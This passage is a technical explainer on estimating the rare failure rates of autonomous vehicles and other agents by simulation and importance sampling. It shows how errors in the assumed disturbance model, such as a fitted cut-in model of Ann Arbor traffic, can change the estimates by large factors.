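# How Estimates of an Agent's Failure Rate Depend on the Assumed Model of Disturbances

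## What a simulated failure rate measures

An autonomous agent senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person choosing each action. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery drones and software assistants that carry out tasks on a computer. Before releasing an agent, its developers want to know how often it will fail, but counting failures in service takes too long if it rarely fails. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) calculated from 2013 United States figures that vehicles covered about 530,000 miles for every crash reported to the police and 99 million miles for every fatal one. A test fleet would need to drive many times those distances to measure either rate, and developers may have to repeat the testing after a software change.

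Developers estimate a driving agent's failure rate by simulation. For each run, a program draws the traffic, weather and sensor noise at random from a probability model and tests the agent under those conditions. It then counts the runs that end in failure. The resulting failure rate can be correct to several digits for that probability model and still be wrong for real roads.

### A car cuts in

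A car under automatic control is driving on a motorway when a second car moves into its lane a short way ahead. If the gap is small and the second car is slower, the automated car has to brake, and occasionally it cannot brake hard enough. The automated car is the *agent under test*, and its software stays fixed while the estimate runs. A *disturbance* is anything random that the agent does not control. In this example, the disturbances are the second car's speed, the gap when it crosses the lane marking, and the rate at which the gap closes.

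Zhao and colleagues modeled this situation on recordings of ordinary driving around Ann Arbor, Michigan. Instruments on 98 sedans had recorded 403,581 lane changes ahead of them, and the gap was shrinking in more than 173,000 of these. The researchers fitted probability distributions to that subset. To simulate a cut-in, their program draws the second car's speed from the recorded histogram, then the inverse of the gap, then the inverse of the time to collision (the time until impact if neither car changed speed), and calculates the automated car's speed from these. They used inverses so that the dangerous cut-ins would lie in the upper *tail*, the part of a distribution that holds its rare, extreme values.

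The program draws disturbances from a distribution called the *nominal model*, written $\hat p$ when it is fitted to data. In use, the agent will meet disturbances from the *deployment distribution*, $p^*$, which is unknown.

Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* lists expert knowledge as the alternative to fitting a nominal model to recordings. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, simulated a car approaching a pedestrian and chose the variances of the sensor noise and the pedestrian's acceleration by hand, to reflect "relatively small sensor noise". Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the software of a commercial self-driving truck without measuring its sensors. They set the noise to the most that a safety requirement would allow,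 with a standard deviation of 2 metres in the measured distance to a car 50 metres ahead. They argue that a sensor that meets the requirement can only do better. That holds if real errors differ from the assumed ones only in size. An error that persists from one moment to the next could satisfy a limit on each reading and still distort the truck's estimate of its surroundings more than independent noise would.

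### Failure probability as an average

Let $x$ stand for all the disturbances in one run. In the cut-in, $x$ is three numbers. In longer simulations a new disturbance arrives at every time step, and the run produces a *trajectory* $\tau$: the full record of states, sensor readings, actions and disturbances. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, write the probability of a trajectory as a product:

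$$p(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} d(x_t \mid s_t)\; g(o_t \mid x_t, s_t)\; \pi(a_t \mid x_t, o_t)\; h(s_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t, s_t)$$

The first factor gives the starting state $s_1$. At each step, $d$ gives the chance of disturbance $x_t$ in the current state, $g$ gives the chance of the sensor reading $o_t$, $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing action $a_t$, and $h$ describes the physics of the transition to the next state. The assumption about how the outside world behaves is mainly in $d$.

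The analyst chooses a score $f(\tau)$ and a threshold $\gamma$, and a run counts as a failure when the score reaches the threshold. Zhao and colleagues counted a crash when the gap fell below zero, and separately counted a "conflict" when the automated car entered a zone reaching 30 feet behind the other car's rear bumper. These events have very different rates, so a failure rate means little without a definition of the failure.

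Now define an indicator that equals 1 when a run fails and 0 when it does not. Its average over the disturbance model is the *failure probability*:

$$\mu(p) = \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(\tau)\ge\gamma\}\big] = \int_{F} p(x)\,dx$$

where $F$ is the set of disturbances that make the agent fail. (The integral form treats the outcome of a run as settled once $x$ is given.) The agent determines $F$. The disturbance model determines how much probability falls inside it. The result is a probability per run, here per cut-in, and turning it into a rate per mile takes a further figure for how often cut-ins happen. In the Ann Arbor data a car met a closing one every 7.64 miles.

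A much smaller example makes the arithmetic visible. Let the disturbance be a single number $x$ with a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the agent fail whenever $x$ exceeds 5. One can think of $x$ as the harshness of a cut-in, with typical ones near zero. Then

$$\mu = \int_5^\infty \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-x^2/2}\,dx = 2.87\times10^{-7}$$

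or about one failure in 3.5 million runs. In their 2023 paper, Delecki and colleagues use a near twin of this example, with failure on both sides of the curve, which doubles the probability.

### Why plain simulation is too slow

The obvious method is to draw $N$ runs from the nominal model and report the fraction that fail. Statisticians call this Monte Carlo estimation. Its typical error, as a share of the true value, is

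$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{\mu N}}$$

so a relative error of $\epsilon$ takes roughly $1/(\mu\epsilon^2)$ runs. The rarer the failure, the longer the wait. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the case of a failure probability of one in a billion, where a 10 per cent error takes $10^{11}$ runs. The bell-curve agent needs about 350 million.

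Running enough random simulations to measure a rare failure is easy for a toy model but impractical for a complete driving system. Warner and colleagues ran the commercial truck software through 2,000 randomly drawn cut-ins, which took about 26 hours, and saw no collisions. A simple textbook driver model crashed in 40.1 per cent of runs under Monte Carlo testing. Zero failures in 2,000 runs is still consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure probability as high as one in 670. At the same pace, 350 million runs would take more than 500 years.

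### Importance sampling

The way round this is to make failures common on purpose and then correct for having done so. Choose another distribution $q$, the *proposal*, that yields dangerous disturbances more often. Multiply and divide the integrand by $q$:

$$\mu(\hat p) = \int_F \hat p(x)\,dx = \int_F \frac{\hat p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_q\big[w(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{x\in F\}\big], \qquad w(x)=\frac{\hat p(x)}{q(x)}$$

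The ratio $w$ is the *likelihood ratio*: the probability of a disturbance under the nominal model divided by its probability under the proposal. Draw $N$ runs from $q$ and average the weighted failures:

$$\hat\mu_N = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{x_i\in F\}$$

A failure that the proposal made a thousand times likelier gets a weight of one thousandth. The proposal $q$ must give some probability to every failure that is possible under $\hat p$, because the sum omits any failure that has zero probability under $q$.

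Shifting the curve in the bell-curve example to centre on 5 makes half of all runs fail. The weight of a run is $e^{12.5-5x}$, so no failing run has a weight above about 3.7 millionths. The variance implies that about 570 runs give the same precision as 350 million without the shift.

The best possible proposal is $\hat p$ restricted to the failures. Every weight would then equal $\mu(\hat p)$ and a single run would suffice, but writing that proposal down requires already knowing $\mu(\hat p)$. Practical methods approach it by repeated adjustment. Using one such method, Zhao and colleagues estimated the crash rate of their simulated car, to within 20 per cent at 80 per cent confidence, after 4,020 simulated miles instead of 47 million. Part of this saving comes from skipping the uneventful driving between cut-ins. For conflicts, where they give both counts, reweighting cut the number of runs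 by a factor of 16, from 5,900 to 364, while the number of miles fell by a factor of about 2,800. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) simulated camera images and surrounded their car with learned drivers. They reported a gain of 2 to 20 times over plain simulation.

The weighting distinguishes an estimate from a search. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) lists finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. One of the search methods that Warner and colleagues used made the truck collide in 94.6 per cent of runs, but that percentage describes the search rather than the truck.

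### What "unbiased" refers to

The importance-sampling estimator is an unbiased estimator of $\mu(\hat p)$ for any admissible proposal $q$. In the derivation above, $q$ cancels but $\hat p$ remains, because it is in the numerator of every weight, and $p^*$ does not appear at all.

If real cut-ins followed a slightly wider bell curve than the standard one, the 570 runs would still give an estimate of about $2.87\times10^{-7}$, because the weights use the standard curve. To estimate $\mu(p^*)$ from the same runs, the analyst would have to know $p^*$ and put it in the numerator of the weights.

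For trajectories the point is sharper still. In their 2024 paper, Delecki and colleagues divide the nominal probability of a trajectory by its probability under the proposal, and nearly everything cancels:

$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{d(x_t\mid s_t)}{q(x_t\mid s_t)}$$

The physics, the sensors and the agent's rule contribute the same factors to a trajectory's probability under the assumed disturbance model and under the proposal, so they cancel in the weight. The assumed disturbance model remains, entering the weight once per time step. The weights can therefore be computed without writing out the simulator's physics as a formula, but a mistake in the physics doesn't show up in them, and no choice of proposal can correct it.

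Published descriptions often blur the difference between a failure rate under a model and the rate in the real world. Zhao and colleagues call their accelerated test unbiased because its conflict rate converges to the rate from plain simulation. This comparison is a sound check on the reweighting, but both rates come from the same fitted model of lane changes, so they would agree even if that model were badly wrong. DNV, which sells assurance services, writes in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that the weights reflect how likely a scenario would be under the "true nominal operating conditions". "True" is too strong, because testers can only base the weights on a model of those conditions.

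Other papers are more careful. O'Kelly and colleagues write that their accident probability is "only meaningful insofar as" the distribution of road conditions and human driving can be estimated. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) uses "unbiased" in a stricter sense, which requires both the simulated drivers' behaviour and the simulated frequency of safety-critical events to match naturalistic driving data (recordings of ordinary traffic taken without instructing the drivers). It also warns that realistic everyday behaviour does not guarantee a realistic frequency of dangerous events, because the recordings contain so few of them.

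### Three numbers and four errors

It helps to distinguish three numbers. The computed estimate $\hat\mu_N$ is the program's output, which changes a little with each new batch of runs. The *model failure rate* $\mu(\hat p)$ is the value the estimate would converge to with unlimited runs. The *deployment failure rate* $\mu(p^*)$ is the one that developers and other road users care about.

Researchers who simulate factories and hospitals have long made the same separation. In *A Nonparametric Bayesian Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Stochastic Simulation*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2019) write the output of one run as $\mu(F)$ plus random error, where $F$ is the assumed input distribution. They want to estimate $\mu(F^c)$, the value at the correct distribution, which is unknown. An ordinary confidence interval computed from the runs is for $\mu(F)$. *Uncertainty Quantification using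 Simulation Output* (2023) states that its intervals are of this kind, conditional on the given simulation model.

The difference between the reported estimate and the deployment failure rate has four parts. Let $p^\circ$ be the model the fitting procedure would produce with unlimited data from the same source. Let $\mu_{\text{sim}}$ be the failure probability computed with the simulator's versions of the physics and the agent, which equals $\mu$ if the simulator is faithful.

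| Source of error | Difference | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | $\hat\mu_N-\mu_{\text{sim}}(\hat p)$ | More runs, or a better proposal |
| Limited data | $\mu_{\text{sim}}(\hat p)-\mu_{\text{sim}}(p^\circ)$ | More recordings |
| Form of the model | $\mu_{\text{sim}}(p^\circ)-\mu_{\text{sim}}(p^*)$ | A more suitable family of distributions, more representative recordings |
| Simulator | $\mu_{\text{sim}}(p^*)-\mu(p^*)$ | Better physics and sensors, a closer copy of the agent |

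The four differences add up to $\hat\mu_N-\mu(p^*)$. Running more simulations shrinks the sampling error in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ but doesn't change the other three. The differences can have opposite signs, so the total may be small even when individual errors are large.

Error from limited data arises because another month of recordings would have produced a slightly different $\hat p$. Simulation researchers call the resulting uncertainty in the answer *input uncertainty*. *Quantifying Distributional Input Uncertainty via Inflated Kolmogorov-Smirnov Confidence Band* (2024) separates its variance from the variance due to a finite number of runs. Xie and colleagues prove that as the number of runs grows with the data fixed, their interval for the answer stops narrowing at a width that depends only on the data. They also estimate how much of the current width comes from each source, so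 an analyst can judge whether more runs are worthwhile.

Xie and colleagues note that if the fitted family has the wrong shape, the error persists however large the data set becomes. For the cut-in model, Zhao and colleagues found that the exponential and Pareto families described the inverse time to collision almost equally well, with a difference of 0.23 per cent on a standard score of fit. They chose the exponential "for simplicity". But a Pareto tail thins out far more slowly than an exponential one, and the crashes come from the tail, so the score barely reflected the difference that matters most for the crash rate. They also assumed that the second car holds its speed throughout the lane change.

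The same row of the table also has to cover recordings from the wrong population. A model fitted to unlimited data from Ann Arbor would converge on how people drive in Ann Arbor, which may differ from how people drive elsewhere. Recordings of people driving among other people also don't show how they would treat an automated car, a gap that O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge in their own highway data.

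The remaining source of error is the simulator itself. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving tests. It distinguishes six components that may be real or simulated: the road scenario, the other road users, perception, localization (the car's estimate of its own position), actuation, and the computer that runs the driving software. Errors in the scenario and the road users mostly belong to the disturbance model. Errors in the other four can make a simulated car respond differently from the real one to an identical cut-in. A simulator more benign than reality gives engineers false confidence, while a harsher one leads them to chase faults that the real car does not have. Only 61 of the 235 studies reported measurements of more than one of sensor realism, driving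 behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes, so it is hard to say how much a given simulator flaw changes a failure rate.

Zhao and colleagues estimated the crash rate of a simulated car in simulated traffic. They modelled the car's emergency braking on a 2011 Volvo V60, using track tests, the owner's manual and videos, and they caution that the model may not represent the production system well.

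## How small changes in the disturbance model change the answer

The bell-curve agent fails whenever a standard normal disturbance exceeds 5, which gives a failure probability of $2.87\times10^{-7}$. Suppose that real disturbances follow a slightly different bell curve:

| Real curve, compared with the assumed one | Failure probability | Multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | $2.87\times10^{-7}$ | 1 |
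| Mean higher by 0.1 | $4.8\times10^{-7}$ | 1.7 |
| 1% wider | $3.7\times10^{-7}$ | 1.3 |
| 10% wider | $2.7\times10^{-6}$ | 9.6 |
| 10% narrower | $1.4\times10^{-8}$ | 0.05 |

If the disturbance distribution is 10 per cent wider, the failure threshold is at $5/1.1=4.55$ standard deviations instead of 5, and failures become more than nine times as frequent. An analyst with a hundred recordings could not reliably tell any of these curves from the standard one.

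### The average score over the failures

A short derivation gives the general rule. Let the disturbance model $p_\theta$ depend on a parameter $\theta$, such as its mean or width, and suppose that $\theta$ has no influence on which disturbances make the agent fail. Then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log\mu(p_\theta)=\frac{1}{\mu(p_\theta)}\int_F \frac{\partial p_\theta(x)}{\partial\theta}\,dx=\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\!\left[\frac{\partial\log p_\theta(x)}{\partial\theta}\;\Big|\;x\in F\right]$$

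The derivative inside the last bracket is called the *score*. It is the proportional change in the probability of $x$ for a small increase in $\theta$. The proportional change in the failure probability is the average score over the failures, which an analyst can compute from failing runs the simulation has already produced.

For the mean of the standard bell curve, the score is $x$. The values of $x$ that cause failure cluster just past the threshold and average 5.19, so raising the mean by 0.1 should multiply the failure probability by $e^{0.519}=1.68$. The true factor is 1.67. For the width, the score is $x^2-1$, which averages 25.9 over the failures, so widening the curve by 1 per cent should raise the failure probability by about 30 per cent. The true increase is 29 per cent. The rule is accurate only for small changes. For a 10 per cent widening, it predicts a factor of 13, but the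 true factor is 9.6.

When the threshold $a$ is far out in the tail, the average score for the width is roughly $a^2$, so the estimated failure probability becomes more sensitive to the width as failures get rarer. If the agent failed at 3 instead of 5, widening the disturbance distribution by 10 per cent would multiply its failure probability by only 2.4. The estimates therefore depend most on the assumed width for the agents that most need accelerated simulation.

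An extreme example comes from Boeing. In *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Extremely Rare Accidents*, Romani de Oliveira and Musiak (2018) simulated an airliner flying between two peaks with a faulty altimeter, whose error was normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 feet. In still air, the aircraft hits the ground only if it flies about 1,400 feet too low and the pilot takes more than about 200 seconds to react. They estimated the probability of this at $3.24\times10^{-46}$ per flight. Because the altitude error has to reach about fourteen standard deviations, increasing the standard deviation by 10 per cent would multiply the estimate by more than 20 million. Leaving out wind also in effect assumed that its speed was always zero. Adding a random steady wind to the model raised the estimate to $1.66\times10^{-21}$.

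Making a disturbance more variable can make failure less likely. In *Optimal Importance Sampling Densities for Estimating Several Expectations at Once*, Beh and Morio (2026) describe a system with two standard normal inputs that fails when $x_1\ge 3+x_2^2/2$. A large positive or negative $x_2$ moves the system away from failure, so widening the distribution of $x_2$ by 1 per cent lowers the failure probability by about 0.8 per cent. The paper also shows that runs chosen for estimating the failure probability are less well suited to estimating its sensitivity. In its variants of this example, using perfect failure samples for both estimates takes 20 to 60 per cent more runs than the best compromise.

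### Errors that build up over a run

The likelihood ratio of a trajectory has one factor per time step, so small errors multiply. If each disturbance along a failing path of 100 steps is 5 per cent more likely than under the nominal model, the whole path is $1.05^{100}$, or about 130, times as likely.

The effect on the overall failure probability depends on the kind of error. Suppose an agent adds up $T$ independent standard normal disturbances and fails when the sum exceeds $5\sqrt T$, five times its standard deviation. The nominal failure probability is $2.87\times10^{-7}$ for any $T$. The table shows how many times too low this figure is under each of three modelling errors.

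| Steps | Mean too low by 0.1 at each step | Width 10% too small | Correlation of 0.1 between every two steps left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 9.6 | no effect |
| 10 | 4.9 | 9.6 | 500 |
| 100 | 110 | 9.6 | 227,000 |

An error in the mean adds the same amount at every step, so its effect on the sum grows in proportion to $T$, while the random spread of the sum grows only as $\sqrt T$. An error in the width scales the whole sum by the same factor at any $T$. A correlation of 0.1 between each pair of disturbances raises the variance of the sum from $T$ to $T(1+0.1(T-1))$, because disturbances that tend to have the same sign cancel each other less often.

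Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, consider an aircraft that approaches a runway in ten steps while gusts push it sideways. It fails if it lands too far from the centre line. Because the aircraft makes no corrections, a formula gives its exact failure probability, which is $4.02\times10^{-13}$ for independent gusts. With a correlation of 0.1 between each pair of gusts, the same formula gives $1.2\times10^{-9}$, about 3,000 times as much, although a histogram of gust strengths would look the same in both cases. The paper's importance-sampling estimate, from ten million simulated landings, was 19 per cent below the exact value for independent gusts, a much smaller error than wrongly assuming independence would cause.

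Correlation also affects whether a search finds the failure. Plain simulation would take more than a trillion landings per failure if the gusts were independent, but roughly 800 million with the correlation. Lipkis and Agogino warn that neglecting a small correlation between steps can make a real failure mode "undiscoverable".

A correlation that fades quickly matters much less. If neighbouring disturbances had a correlation of 0.1, those two steps apart 0.01, and so on, the standard deviation of the sum over a long run would be about 11 per cent larger than if the disturbances were independent. A five-standard-deviation failure would become about eleven times as likely. An analyst therefore needs to know how long the correlation lasts as well as how strongly neighbouring disturbances are correlated. The same applies to sensor errors that last for several readings.

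Many testing methods assume that disturbances are independent across time. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), which searches for failures in an aircraft collision-avoidance system, makes this assumption but lets the distribution depend on the simulator's state. Disturbances can therefore still be correlated if the state retains some information about the past. For example, the turbulence model that Romani de Oliveira and Musiak used passes independent noise through a filter, with settings that someone has to choose, so that successive gusts resemble each other.

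### Reweighting runs already made

An analyst who doubts the nominal model doesn't always have to simulate again. If the original runs came from a proposal $q$, the failure probability under another disturbance model $p'$ is approximately

$$\hat\mu(p')=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p'(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf 1\{x_i\in F\}$$

Widening the bell curve by 10 per cent changes only the numerator of the weights, so the 570 runs from the bell-curve example can be reweighted. They then give the new failure probability to within about 9 per cent.

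Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues (2012), in *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis*, build a sensitivity analysis on this idea. For each input, they find the distribution closest to the original that has a chosen new mean or variance, then reweight the existing runs. In one example, a river may overflow a dyke, and about 86 of 100,000 simulated cases ended in a flood. The flood probability depended strongly on the mean river flow and the friction of the river bed, and hardly at all on the height of the bed at either end of the stretch. A safety team could use such a result to decide which input to measure more carefully.

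Comparing inputs requires a common scale, which Lemaître and colleagues found hard to define. In the flood example, they shifted each input's mean by a fraction of its standard deviation. A shift of 10 per cent of the mean would be modest for an input with mean 1 and variance 1, but would move an input with mean 10,000 and variance 1 by a thousand standard deviations.

Reweighting doesn't work when the original runs contain no failures. For the 2,000 collision-free cut-ins of Warner and colleagues, the reweighted estimate is zero under every disturbance model. Reweighting also can't account for disturbances that the original distribution excluded. For example, the cut-in runs of Zhao and colleagues contain no data on speeds outside the recorded histogram.

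Lemaître and colleagues also require the squared weights to have a finite average. For runs sampled directly from a standard bell curve, this condition fails once the new bell curve is more than 41 per cent wider. It also fails whenever an exponential tail is replaced with a Pareto tail, and these two families fitted the Ann Arbor cut-ins almost equally well. The ratio of the Pareto density to the exponential density grows without limit, so an occasional extreme run can outweigh all the others. Until such a run occurs, the estimate tends to be too low and can look stable.

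Long trajectories cause the same trouble with much smaller changes. Take runs made of independent standard normal disturbances and reweight them for a curve 10 per cent wider at each step. With 100 steps, the uneven weights cut the effective number of runs by a factor of about 10. With 1,000 steps the factor is about six billion. (The effective number of runs is the number of equally weighted runs that would give the same precision.)

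Lipkis and Agogino draw each gust from the nominal model with probability 0.05 and otherwise from a shifted one, which keeps the weight for a single step below 20. This cap helps, but over ten steps the product of the weights can still approach $20^{10}$, about ten trillion. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives an error bound for reweighted failure probabilities that depends on the largest weight allowed.

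Romani de Oliveira and Musiak divide the range of their main inputs into boxes instead of sampling those inputs at random. They simulate the flight at the centre of each box and add up the probabilities of the boxes that contain crashes. For a new distribution, they recompute the box probabilities without rerunning the simulations. They caution that boxes laid out for the old distribution may fit the new one badly.

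### Neural bridge sampling

A faster estimator makes it practical to rerun the whole analysis when the disturbances or the agent change. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, present one for this purpose. Their method starts from the nominal model, which they call $P_0$, and moves towards the failures through a series of distributions $P_1,\dots,P_K$. Each one multiplies the nominal density by a penalty on runs that avoid failure, and the penalty gets steeper at every stage. If $Z_k$ is the total weight left after stage $k$, then

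$$\mu(P_0)=\left(\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{Z_k}{Z_{k-1}}\right)P_K(F)$$

where $P_K(F)$ is the share of failures in the last distribution. None of these factors is tiny, so a moderate number of runs can measure each of them. Neural networks reshape neighbouring distributions so that they overlap more, which reduces the error in the ratios. The cost grows with $(\log\mu)^2$ instead of $1/\mu$.

Sinha and colleagues first tested a controller that drives a simulated car up a hill. Other researchers had proved that it reached the required score from every starting position in a given range, provided the car started at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting speed, the controller failed with probability $1.6\times10^{-5}$. The proof remained correct, but its disturbance model allowed only a starting speed of zero.

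They then compared two rocket designs that land in gusty wind. One missed a landing pad 15 metres in radius with probability $2.3\times10^{-5}$, and the other with probability $2.4\times10^{-4}$. They also compared two car-racing programs with nearly equal average scores, 903 and 899. The program that averaged 903 was more likely to have a disastrous race, with a probability of about $2.5\times10^{-5}$, compared with $9.5\times10^{-6}$ for the other.

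All these comparisons use one wind model and one generator of race tracks. Sinha and colleagues assume that $P_0$ is known and warn that a gap between it and reality could lead to overconfidence. Even a small gap could affect whether the better rocket meets its target failure rate of $10^{-5}$. Its estimated rate was 2.3 times the target, but if its failures behaved like the tail of a bell curve, gusts about 5 per cent weaker would be enough for it to pass.

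### Whether comparisons survive

Developers often want to know which of two agents is safer, or whether a new version is worse than the old one. An error in the disturbance model affects both estimates, so one might hope that it cancels in their ratio. The score rule shows when it does:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log\frac{\mu_A}{\mu_B}=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{score}\mid F_A\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\text{score}\mid F_B\big]$$

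The ratio of two agents' failure rates is stable if the agents fail under similar disturbances. Suppose that agent A fails when $x$ exceeds 5 and agent B fails when the same $x$ exceeds 4.8. B fails 2.8 times as often as A under the standard bell curve and 2.3 times as often under the 10 per cent wider one, even though the wider curve raises A's failure rate more than ninefold. B can never be safer than A here, because every disturbance that makes A fail also makes B fail.

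Aviation relies on such a ratio to judge collision-avoidance systems, which tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The *risk ratio* is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it:

$$R(p)=\frac{\mu_{\text{with}}(p)}{\mu_{\text{without}}(p)}$$

A risk ratio $R$ of 0.1 means that the system removes 90 per cent of the risk. The nominal model $p$ is an *encounter model*, a probability distribution over how two aircraft approach each other, including their altitudes, speeds, turns and climbs. Analysts usually fit it to radar recordings. If encounters are twice as common as they believed, the risk per flight hour doubles both with and without the system, so $R$ stays the same.

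The mix of encounters does not cancel in this way. Suppose a system prevents every near collision except those in which the other aircraft manoeuvres at the last moment. If such cases make up 2 per cent of the near collisions that would happen without the system, $R$ is 0.02. If their real share is 4 per cent, $R$ is 0.04, even if the total without the system is unchanged.

Lee and colleagues compared prototypes of ACAS X, a new collision-avoidance system, with its predecessor, TCAS. They ran two simulators in parallel and searched for the most likely encounter in which ACAS X fails and TCAS does not. The search identifies the kind of encounter whose assumed frequency could change the comparison, but it does not estimate a failure rate.

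When two agents have different weaknesses, a small error in the disturbance model can reverse their ranking. Suppose agent A fails when the harshness of a cut-in, $x_1$, exceeds 4.5, and agent B fails when a sensor error, $x_2$, exceeds 4.7. If both disturbances are standard normal, the failure probabilities are $3.4\times10^{-6}$ for A and $1.3\times10^{-6}$ for B, so B looks safer. But if real sensor errors have a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, B's failure probability is about $9.7\times10^{-6}$, nearly three times A's.

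The ranking changes once the spread of $x_2$ is 4.4 per cent larger than assumed. Applying the score rule to failures from the original simulation gives an estimate of 4.2 per cent for this threshold, so the analyst could have found the sensitivity without new runs. Ruling out a difference that large between the true and assumed spread at 95 per cent confidence would take roughly a thousand independent measurements of the sensor error, even if its distribution is known to be normal.

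## Fitting models of other drivers from driving logs

A small change in the assumed spread of a disturbance can change the estimated failure rate tenfold, so the source of that spread matters. For traffic, analysts usually record ordinary driving, extract the events they want to simulate, choose a few variables that describe each event, fit a probability distribution to them, and draw new events from it.

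### The cut-in model, step by step

Zhao and colleagues built their cut-in model from data collected in the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a programme that recorded the everyday driving of 2,842 vehicles in Ann Arbor for more than two years. By April 2015 the vehicles had logged 34.9 million miles. The cut-in data came from 98 sedans that carried a camera system to measure the distance to the car ahead and the position of the lane markings. The error in the measured distance was about 5 per cent at 45 metres and 10 per cent at 90 metres.

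The researchers timed each lane change at the moment when the centre line of the second car crossed the marking. They kept those in which both cars were moving at 2 to 40 metres per second and the gap was between 0.1 and 75 metres. They then dropped the 57 per cent in which the gap was not shrinking, which look harmless in their simulation because the second car holds its speed. The model therefore leaves out drivers who cut in at a matching speed and then brake hard, as can happen on a real road.

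Three variables describe each remaining event: the second car's speed $v$, the inverse gap $r$ and the inverse time to collision $c$. The histogram of speeds has two peaks, one for local roads and one for highways. For the inverse gap, software compared 17 families of distributions by the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Zhao and colleagues chose a Pareto distribution and used the same one at every speed, because speed made little difference to the gaps. The inverse time to collision follows an exponential distribution whose mean $\lambda(v)$ falls as speed rises. The nominal model is therefore a product:

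$$\hat p(v,r,c)=h(v)\,f(r)\,\frac{1}{\lambda(v)}\,e^{-c/\lambda(v)}$$

Here $h$ is the speed histogram and $f$ is the Pareto density. The closing speed is $c/r$, and adding it to $v$ gives the automated car's speed.

Zhao and colleagues also used the model to estimate injuries, weighting each simulated crash by the chance of a moderate or worse injury at its impact speed. Accelerated testing needed 18,600 times fewer miles than ordinary driving to make this estimate, a larger reduction than for conflicts or crashes.

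### Separate curves for ordinary and extreme cut-ins

Analysts usually fit the model by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the recorded data most probable. For an exponential distribution, this sets the mean to the average of the recorded values. A few hundred extreme cut-ins barely change an average over many thousands, but the fitted mean also determines how often the simulation produces extreme cut-ins. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, identify this as a weakness of the single-curve model.

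Their remedy is to cut the range of a variable into $k$ pieces and give each piece its own curve $f_i$ and its own share of the probability $\pi_i$. If $n_i$ recordings fall in piece $i$, the logarithm of the likelihood becomes

$$\log L=\sum_{i=1}^{k} n_i\log\pi_i+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\;\sum_{x_j\in\text{piece } i}\log f_i(x_j)$$

No term contains parameters from more than one piece. The best value of $\pi_i$ is the share of the data in piece $i$, and the curve fitted to the tail depends only on recordings in the tail.

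An invented population of drivers shows how much this helps. Let 99 per cent of cut-ins have a harshness drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and let the other 1 per cent, by reckless drivers, have mean 2. The automated car crashes when harshness exceeds 15. With unlimited data, the fits would give these crash probabilities per cut-in:

| Model | Crash probability | Share of the true value |
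|---|---|---|
| True mixture | $5.8\times10^{-6}$ | 1 |
| One exponential curve | $3.5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.06 |
| Two exponential pieces, cut at 6 | $1.3\times10^{-6}$ | 0.23 |

The piecewise fit removes much of the error, but its estimate is still less than a quarter of the true value. Careful drivers make 83 per cent of the cut-ins harsher than 6, so the tail curve mostly reflects their driving, but reckless drivers cause 95 per cent of the crashes. Raising the threshold above 6 would reduce the error but leave fewer recordings to fit.

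For the Ann Arbor data, Huang and colleagues used three exponential pieces for the inverse gap. For the inverse time to collision, they combined two bell curves for ordinary values with an exponential tail. The new model has 18 parameters instead of 4 and follows the recorded histograms more closely. In an earlier version of the work, *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in the Frontal Cut-in Scenario*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2016) mention that the fitted density jumps at the cut between pieces. The jump comes from the method, since nothing in traffic changes abruptly at that value.

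The estimated crash probability was $7.4\times10^{-7}$ per cut-in. Reaching the target precision took 7,840 runs with a piecewise proposal, 12,320 with a single-curve proposal, and about 55 million with plain simulation. The reduction in runs comes from better sampling and is not evidence that the new nominal model gives a more accurate crash rate. The two proposals also gave similar estimates.

### Why a good fit reveals little about crashes

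That crash probability also makes it possible to calculate how strongly a likelihood score reacts to an error in the dangerous cut-ins. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of real cut-ins would cause a crash, and that a fitted model makes all of these ten times too rare but gets the relative frequency of everything else right. Over $n$ recordings, the error lowers the log-likelihood on average by

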